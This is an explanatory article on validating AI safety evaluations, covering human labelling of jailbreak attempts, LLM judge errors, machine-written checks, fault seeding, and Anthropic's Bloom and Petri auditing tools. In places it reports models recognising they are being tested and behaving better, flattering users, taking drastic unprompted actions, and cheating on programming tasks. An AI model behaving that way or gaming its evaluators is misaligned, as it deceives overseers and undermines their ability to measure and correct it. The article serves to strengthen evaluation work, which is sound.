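Reviewers can't defer to the judge if they don't see its verdict, so blind review reduces one source of bias in the labels. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI labelled 600 attempted jailbreaks, then relabelled every case where the human label and the judge disagreed, without showing reviewers either verdict. The published false-alarm rate of 2.3% and miss rate of 23.6% use the final labels. Together with the overall agreement of 89.0%, these rates imply that the judge missed about 58 of 245 successful jailbreaks. Because only disagreements were relabelled, the review could not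 find successful jailbreaks that both the judge and the original human label had missed. If 3% of the roughly 350 responses that both had passed were successful jailbreaks, the miss rate would be about 27%.

A simpler safeguard is to keep the first labels unchanged. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares its judge's verdicts with one rater's sealed labels. The judge matched 35 of 38 compliance labels but only 5 of 27 labels for safe help. Revising the labels after seeing the judge's verdicts might have hidden how differently the rater and the judge applied the safe-help category.

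### Double labelling and samples of agreements

In double labelling, two people label every output without seeing each other's labels or the judge's, and a third settles their disagreements. This catches most random mistakes. In the example with 10,000 outputs, if all three annotators erred independently 2% of the time, double labelling would cut the number of safe outputs labelled unsafe from 196 to about 12 and raise a perfect judge's measured recall from 51% to 94%.

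The improvement would be smaller in practice, because annotators tend to make the same mistakes on difficult responses. Double labelling also more than doubles the work. FAR.AI double-labelled only 20% of its sample, which was enough to estimate a kappa of 0.80 between annotators but not to correct labels in the other 80%.

Reviewing agreements as well as disagreements can reveal errors that judge and human share. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show how to do this with medical tests. They sort specimens into four groups by the results of two tests, retest a random sample from each group with a reliable method, and scale the findings up to the whole group. In their example, 3,000 specimens need only 800 retests.

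| Results re-examined | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Disagreements only | 98.6% |
| Random samples of agreements and disagreements | 95.6% |

The original figure is too low, and the one based on disagreements is too high. Hawkins and colleagues show that errors in the reference labels can bias the original figure in either direction, so an evaluator can't assume that imperfect labels only make a judge look worse than it is.

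The method needs a better standard than the original labels, such as a panel of experts who discuss each response with the policy in front of them. It is also less effective when unsafe outputs are rare, because the judge and the human labelers both mark so many outputs safe. If reviewers read 300 of about 9,600 such outputs and found none unsafe, up to 1% of the group, or 96 outputs, could still be unsafe. That is nearly half the number of known unsafe outputs in the example.

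An evaluator with a limited budget can have a second person read every output that either the judge or the first annotator marked unsafe, plus a random sample of the rest. In the example with a perfect judge, this would take 396 labels plus the sample, far fewer than the 10,000 needed to label every output again. The second reader would catch most of the 196 wrong labels that caused the low measured recall.

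### Disputed labels and two sets of results

Adding annotators cannot settle cases that the policy leaves open. Evaluators can label these cases "disputed" and calculate the results twice, counting disputed outputs first as safe and then as unsafe. The FDA suggests the same approach for unclear test results and warns that discarding them can bias the estimates.

If reviewers check 100 flagged outputs and label 60 unsafe, 25 disputed and 15 safe, the judge's precision is between 60% and 85%. Dropping the disputed outputs would give 80% and hide the uncertainty. A range this wide is a reason to clarify the policy before buying more labels.

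A majority vote can hide these cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting annotators select every answer they find reasonable, because humans and judges may resolve the same ambiguity differently when annotators must choose one. In a test with five commercial models rating toxicity, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the paper's method picked.

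Splitting one difficult question into two can also show where people disagree. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives separate scores for whether a response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. A response can condemn an act and still give usable instructions. The paper says the separate scores make disagreements easier to interpret, but it doesn't claim that they make annotators more consistent.

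### Labels from models, checked by experts

Language models can label far more outputs than people can, and experts can then check a sample, as Yang and colleagues did for C-SafeQA. If experts mostly check cases on which the models disagree, they will see few of the errors that the models share. Experts therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, and the judge under test should not be one of the labelling models.

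Model labels also depend on the model used. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Responses may be harder to label than prompts. Individual human annotations matched the model-written labels in *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, for 88.1% of its original prompts but only 72.6% of responses.

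Experts should label each case before they see the model's label. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect with 410 crowdworkers. The suggestions did not make them faster, but scoring models against the resulting annotations raised F1 by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The experts who checked C-SafeQA worked blind, so the cases they inspected avoid this problem.

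## How should machine-written evaluation checks be tested before results are published?

Language models now write parts of evaluations as well as judging the results. They write the test prompts for the target model, the rubric items that describe what a response should contain, and the grading prompts for the judge. They also write assertions, which are pass-or-fail tests run either as a few lines of code or as a yes-or-no question to a judge.

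Any machine-written check can be wrong. Suppose a policy counts a response as unsafe if it encourages self-harm or explains how to do it. A check that fails every response containing the word "overdose" will fail one that tells the user to call an ambulance for an overdose. A check that looks for numbered steps will miss instructions written as a story. A check that requires a helpline number tests for something that isn't in the policy.

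Testing checks on outputs labelled safe can reveal wrongful failures, and testing them on outputs labelled unsafe can reveal misses. Neither test reliably reveals a check that requires something the policy doesn't. For example, if every labelled output happens to include a helpline number, a check that wrongly requires one will cause no errors in testing, and someone would have to compare it with the policy to find the problem.

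### Coverage and false failure rate

Two related papers from 2024 score machine-written checks against human grades. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates checks from the changes developers make to a prompt over time. If a developer adds "Don't reference race in your answer", for example, GPT-4 writes a check for references to race. Some checks were poor. To enforce a rule against unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote checks that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated".

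SPADE fails an output if any check in the set fails it. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the set fails, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it fails. If "bad" means unsafe, these are the recall and false-alarm rate of the whole set.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that gives people more control. A language model proposes criteria, the user edits them, and the model writes several versions of a check for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those grades.

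The researchers compared the two systems on summaries of medical conversations and on product descriptions. They graded every output themselves.

| | Medical summaries | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 84, of which 27 bad | 100, of which 49 bad |
| SPADE: number of checks | 5 | 9 |
| SPADE: coverage | 33% | 49% |
| EvalGen: number of checks | 3 | 4 |
| EvalGen: coverage | 33% | 73% |
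| False failure rate, both systems | 10% | 39% |

The planned limit on the false failure rate was 10% for both tasks. SPADE found no acceptable set of checks for the product descriptions at that limit, so the limit was raised to 40%.

That was reasonable for comparing two systems, but it would be a serious concession in a safety evaluation. The percentages imply that EvalGen's four checks failed 36 of the 49 bad product descriptions and 20 of the 51 good ones. The total of 56 failures is fairly close to the true 49, even though more than a third of them were wrong. The medical checks stayed near the original limit but caught only nine of the 27 bad summaries, so a limit on false failures should be paired with a minimum coverage, meaning the share of bad outputs caught.

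### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen on a task that extracted names of people and organisations from tweets. Five changed their criteria as they graded. Some added a rule after seeing a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted a rule they already had. Two participants first failed any response that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept responses in which most items were proper nouns. One of these two also gave a bad grade twice just to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

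Graders may change their criteria as they work through a batch, which researchers call criteria drift. The first and last grades may then follow different rules, and a check scored against them will appear to make errors where only the grader's criteria changed. Safety evaluators can expect the same when they first apply a new policy. They can grade a pilot batch, revise the policy, and then label everything, including the pilot batch, under the final version.

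The participants also paid more attention to false failures than to misses. When they reviewed the checks' results on outputs they had not graded, only one of the nine went through the outputs to see whether the checks had caught the bad ones. The others mostly inspected outputs that a check had marked as failing. An evaluator who reviews checks this way will find false failures but overlook bad outputs that passed.

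### How false failures accumulate

A check that wrongly fails 2% of safe outputs may look acceptable. If an evaluation uses 20 such checks, their errors are independent, and any failure counts, the share of safe outputs that it flags is:

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

| False failure rate of each check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |
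| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

If 2% of a model's outputs were truly unsafe and the 20 checks caught all of them, the evaluation would report an unsafe rate of about 35%. To keep the combined false failure rate at 5%, each of the 20 checks could wrongly fail at most about one in 390 safe outputs.

Real checks are rarely independent. Shankar and colleagues point out that the combined rate can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of all the rates. For the 20 checks, the combined rate could be as low as 2%, if they all fail the same outputs, or as high as 40%, if no two fail the same output.

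SPADE's tests on nine real applications show how quickly errors accumulate when checks are combined. With all candidate checks in use, the combined false failure rate was 100%, because at least one check in each set failed every output. The researchers then kept only the checks that each failed at most 25% of good outputs. For an application that suggests outfits, 67 checks passed this filter and together failed 88% of the good outputs. For one that summarises lectures, 32 checks together failed 53%. If the 67 checks had erred independently, an average false failure rate of about 3% per check would have produced the 88%.

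SPADE therefore chooses checks by their combined false failure rate. For the outfit application it kept 40 checks, which lowered that rate to 22% but also reduced coverage from 97% to 62%. Both figures come from the same 80 or so labelled outputs that SPADE used to choose the checks, so they would probably be worse on new outputs.

Another remedy is to flag an output only if it fails at least two checks. With 20 independent checks that each have a 2% false-positive rate, this would reduce the combined false-positive rate from 33% to 6%. It would suit a set where several checks test for the same harm. But if each check covers a different part of the policy, an output that breaks only one rule would pass.

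### Testing checks with deliberate faults

A labelled sample can only show whether a check catches faults that occur in the sample. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a check that enforces a 200-word limit. If every labelled output is within the limit, the check catches nothing, and a method that selects checks by coverage would discard it. An evaluator can fill such gaps by adding outputs with known faults, a practice called seeding.

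Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used seeding to check the hidden tests behind a study of LLM judges. In the study, one model wrote programs for four small tasks, and an automated evaluation scored them and kept the best. The hidden tests determined which programs were really correct, so an error in those tests could have suggested a problem with the judge that didn't exist or hidden one that did.

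Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs, with faults such as precomputed answers and suppressed errors. The hidden tests caught 15 but missed one that rearranged the user's own list while sorting it. The test meant to detect this used a list that was already in order, so the program had nothing to rearrange. Similarly, a safety check for dangerous quantities would look sound if none of the seeded outputs contained a quantity.

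Catching 15 of 16 faults is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 70% to nearly 100%. The result also applies only to faults like the ones Gozel thought of.

Gozel looked for a sentence in the task's specification to justify each hidden test and found none for two of them. One required a program to leave the user's list unchanged, and the other required a particular type of error message for certain inputs. Gozel confirmed both problems only after the main experiments had finished, then reran all 1,642 stored programs against each hidden test separately to measure their effect.

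Neither test changed the number of bad programs that the evaluation had accepted. The first one did raise the correctness scores, because every program passed it. Without it, average correctness on one task fell from 0.68 to 0.52 in the first run. For example, a program that passed this unwarranted test and one of two other tests scored 0.67 instead of 0.5. Rubric items that every response passes can likewise inflate a safety score that averages across items.

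The study also tests for redundancy. Gozel calls a hidden test "reachable" if at least one known bad program fails it after passing all the tests that the program-writing model could optimise against. Twelve of the 13 hidden tests were reachable; the exception was the unwarranted test that everything passed. A similar test for safety checks is to count, for each check, the seeded unsafe outputs that no other check catches. A check with a count of zero may be redundant, or the seeded outputs may not cover the fault it was written for.

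### Can models approve criteria written by models?

An evaluator with hundreds of machine-written rubric items may want another model to review them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, ran a large test of this kind on MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by human experts. Under MoReBench's instructions, an item should reflect what most good responses would include and should not depend on one line of argument. For 100 dilemmas, three model judges assessed whether items written by 14 models and by the human experts met this standard of generality.

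| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4's items | The judge's own items | Human items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 88.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.4% | 92.7% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 79.3% | 52.1% |
| Average | 88.5% | | 59.6% |

The average for all model-written items was 80.8%. Judges favouring their own items can't explain much of the gap, since two of the three judges rated several other models' items above their own. The gap also doesn't depend on one strict judge, although all three gave the same verdict on only 69.8% of items.

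The human-written items may really have been narrower. One of them required a response to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist "with an unclear path forward", which many good responses would leave out. But the models may also share a preference for a certain way of writing rubrics. The models that wrote items received the same wording about generality that the judges then applied. No human assessed generality in this comparison, so the result can't show which explanation matters more.

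Generality is only one property of a good check. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the human-written items it flagged as too narrow and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of 11,450 items, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. On the altered items, the scores of five models rose from 52–59% to 94–97%.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that narrow wording had held the scores down. That is plausible, but items that almost every model passes also do less to separate good responses from poor ones. People would have to grade the responses that passed only after the rewrite to determine whether it corrected false failures or stopped catching real ones. In a safety evaluation, a similar rewrite could replace "gives no specific quantities" with "handles quantities responsibly". Scores would rise, and some of the newly passing responses could be unsafe.

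A model reviewer can also make the same error it is supposed to catch. In one of Gozel's tasks, programs had to merge time intervals that touch or overlap. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a perfect score to a program that also merged intervals with a gap between them, and it cited the faulty line as a reason for the score. The automated evaluation accepted 90 bad programs out of the 96 produced in the first run, and 93 out of 96 in the second.

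When Gozel asked the same judge to solve the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in all three, and with it as the judge, the evaluation accepted only four bad programs in a run of 96. Requiring the larger judge to write its own solution before seeing a program eliminated the problem on this task. On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the evaluation accepted 50 and 75 bad programs in the two runs, up from 37 and 41.

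Testing whether a judge could solve all four tasks took 12 requests and cost between 3 and 15 pence. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent test would have the model label seeded outputs with known answers before it reviews any checks. A model that mislabels those outputs is a poor reviewer of the rules for them. A model's approval of a check can help people decide which items to read first, but it can't replace a test against human labels.

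Grading prompts need testing even when they come from well-known software. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from widely used evaluation packages and found that nine were derived from a single prompt, as shown by a typing error they share. Those nine tell the judge to work through the problem step by step when it can already see the answer. In earlier research cited by Gozel, a judge given this kind of instruction accepted 72% of wrong answers.

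### How Bloom and Petri validate generated evaluations

Anthropic has released two tools that automate most of an evaluation. Bloom measures one behaviour that the researcher specifies, such as flattery or sabotage. It generates scenarios, simulates the user and the surrounding software in a conversation with the target model, and has a judge score the transcript from 1 to 10. Its main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

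In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested different models as the judge on 40 transcripts, which they had labelled by hand after finishing the judge's instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers note that they had refined the instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both models.

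A rank correlation doesn't show whether the published share is right. A judge that always scored one point higher than the humans could have a nearly perfect correlation and still put too many transcripts above the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by comparing low, medium and high scores, and report that the judge and humans agreed most at the extremes. But the 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to estimate error rates for any one behaviour.

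The researchers also seeded faults in the target model itself, using hidden instructions to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattering users or growing more and more cheerful. They compared each altered model with an ordinary one in 50 conversations. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so there was little difference to detect. This is good evidence that the whole system, from scenarios to judge, can detect pronounced traits, but weaker evidence that it can detect faint or rare ones.

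Bloom's results also depend on which model conducts the conversations. When GPT-5 conducted them, the altered and ordinary models' scores for growing cheerfulness differed by about one point, compared with about six points when other models did. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was nearly normal, even with an accurate judge.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tests a wider range of behaviour. An auditor model follows written instructions to create a scenario and question the target, and a judge scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions. Anthropic advises users to adapt these dimensions and compare the judge's scores with a few transcripts reviewed by hand before scaling up. In a pilot with 14 target models, Anthropic combined five auditor models with five judges and found slight evidence that some judges favoured their own model family. Averaging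 the judges' scores can reduce this bias, but would not remove errors that all five share.

Petri's developers also saw judges sometimes mark a transcript as "misaligned behavior" against the rubric's instructions, apparently because the judges had detected something else worth reporting. Adding dimensions for such observations sometimes helped, though Anthropic describes the evidence as anecdotal.

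Generated test prompts can fail if they are unrealistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that prompts the auditor to rewrite implausible messages, and staff revised the scenario instructions by hand. Together, the changes led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said they were being tested.

As a side effect, some target models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the revised scenarios. The transcripts suggest this was because opportunities to misbehave came later and were less prominent, so some models never noticed them. A reader could mistake the lower score for safer behaviour. Anthropic recommends testing new scenarios on several models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily. If even those models never misbehave, the scenario may not be testing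 anything.

Realism is still a weakness. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how closely Petri transcripts resembled real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for cheating on programming tasks. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had not given a misleading result in this case.

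### A worked example with 20 checks

Suppose an evaluator plans to run 20 machine-written checks on 10,000 outputs and expects about 2% of the outputs to be unsafe. After a pilot round of grading, the evaluator finalizes the wording of the ten-clause policy and records which clause each check enforces.

People then label two sets of outputs, a development set and a held-out set, without seeing the checks' verdicts. The evaluator repairs the checks using the development set and doesn't use the held-out set until the repairs are finished. All responses to the same prompt go into the same set, so that the held-out set doesn't contain near copies of outputs that guided the repairs.

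| | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe outputs | 300 | 600 |
| Near-miss safe outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Seeded unsafe outputs | 100 | 150 |

The ordinary outputs come from models and prompts like those in the planned evaluation. The near misses are safe outputs that resemble unsafe ones, such as refusals that explain a danger in detail. Such refusals caused all 43 false alarms in the sample Lin and colleagues checked. The unsafe outputs are divided equally among the ten clauses. Some come from older models or successful attacks, and others are safe outputs edited to break one clause.

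On the development set, the 20 checks together fail 99 of the 300 ordinary safe outputs, or 33%. The evaluator counts the failures from each check and finds that a few checks cause most of them. Two checks enforce requirements that aren't in any clause, and dropping them leaves 61 false failures. Of those, 57 come only from four checks that search for particular words. The evaluator drops two of the four because they catch no unsafe output that other checks miss, and rewrites the remaining two as questions for a judge. The 16 checks left wrongly fail five ordinary outputs, or 1.7%.

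Repairs would be harder if all 20 checks had the same 2% false failure rate. Dropping half the checks would still leave a combined rate of 18%, and the evaluator would have to improve nearly every remaining check.

Dropping a check may lower coverage, so the evaluator measures coverage again and finds that the remaining checks catch 95 of the 100 unsafe outputs. The evaluator then freezes the policy, the checks, the grading prompts, the exact version of the judge, and any cutoffs or filters. The frozen rules should also cover checks that crash. SPADE counted a crash as a failed output, so a check that crashed on 1% of safe outputs would have a false failure rate of at least 1%.

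### Deciding in advance what blocks publication

Before opening the held-out set, the evaluator writes down the results that would block publication.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe outputs wrongly failed | At most 3% | 12 of 600 (2.0%) |
| Near-miss safe outputs wrongly failed | At most 15% | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Unsafe outputs caught | At least 90% | 140 of 150 (93%) |
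| Unsafe outputs caught for each clause | At least 10 of 15 | Lowest: 11 of 15 |
| Unsafe outputs in a sample of 750 that passed during the run | At most 3 | 1 |

The near misses need their own row because some target models produce many more of them than others. If 30% of a model's safe outputs were near misses, the checks would wrongly fail about 4% of its safe outputs, twice the rate for ordinary safe outputs.

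A stricter requirement for each clause would often block good checks by chance. If the checks truly caught 90% of unsafe outputs for every clause, and the evaluator required them to catch at least 12 of 15, at least one of the ten clauses would fall short 44% of the time. With a requirement of 10 of 15, that would happen about 2% of the time.

Gozel had a similar problem with a rule for admitting tasks to the study. The rule as written excluded all four tasks, so Gozel reported them all and described the rule as a design error. Evaluators would find most problems of this kind by trying their requirements on the development set first, while they can still change the requirements without having seen the final results.

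If the checks fail a requirement, the evaluator has to repair them and test them on new outputs. The old held-out set has influenced the repairs, so a good score on it would be weak evidence that the checks work. Keeping some labelled outputs in reserve makes this second test possible.

In this example, the checks meet the first four requirements, and the evaluator runs them on the 10,000 outputs. They flag 382, or 3.8%. People then label a mixed sample of 250 flagged and 750 unflagged outputs without knowing which were flagged. They find 122 unsafe outputs in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group. Weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 outputs gives an unsafe rate of about 2.0%, with a cautious range of 1.6% to 2.8%.

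The raw figure of 3.8% would have been nearly twice the estimate of 2.0%, even though the checks met every requirement. Most of the range above 2.0% comes from the unflagged outputs, because finding one unsafe output in 750 leaves considerable doubt about how many the checks missed.

### Retesting after a change

The test results apply only to the versions the evaluator froze. If a new version of the judge wrongly failed 4% of ordinary safe outputs instead of 2%, the flag rate in a run like this would rise from 3.8% to about 5.8% even if the target model stayed the same.

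Such changes are easy to miss. While Gozel was preparing the study, an update to one evaluation package changed three prompt strings, removing the phrase "otherwise I WILL DIE" from two of them. The update did not affect the prompt in the experiment, but Gozel could establish that only by comparing the two versions. Two evaluations that both name Petri may also have used different tests, because the realism filter in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, is off by default.

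After changing the judge or grading prompt, the evaluator can run the old and new versions on the same labelled outputs and read every case where their verdicts differ. This takes little human work, since most verdicts will probably match. If the outputs of past runs were stored, the evaluator can also rejudge them to see how much the change moves a published figure.

A change of policy takes more work because it may make some human labels wrong. People have to relabel the outputs that the changed clauses affect before anyone can measure the checks again. If the new policy adds a clause, the evaluator also needs new seeded outputs for it, including near misses. A new model for writing test prompts or playing the user needs a different test, because outputs collected with the old model can't show how the new one behaves. The evaluator can repeat Gupta and colleagues' comparison, using a target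 model with a known fault and an ordinary one.
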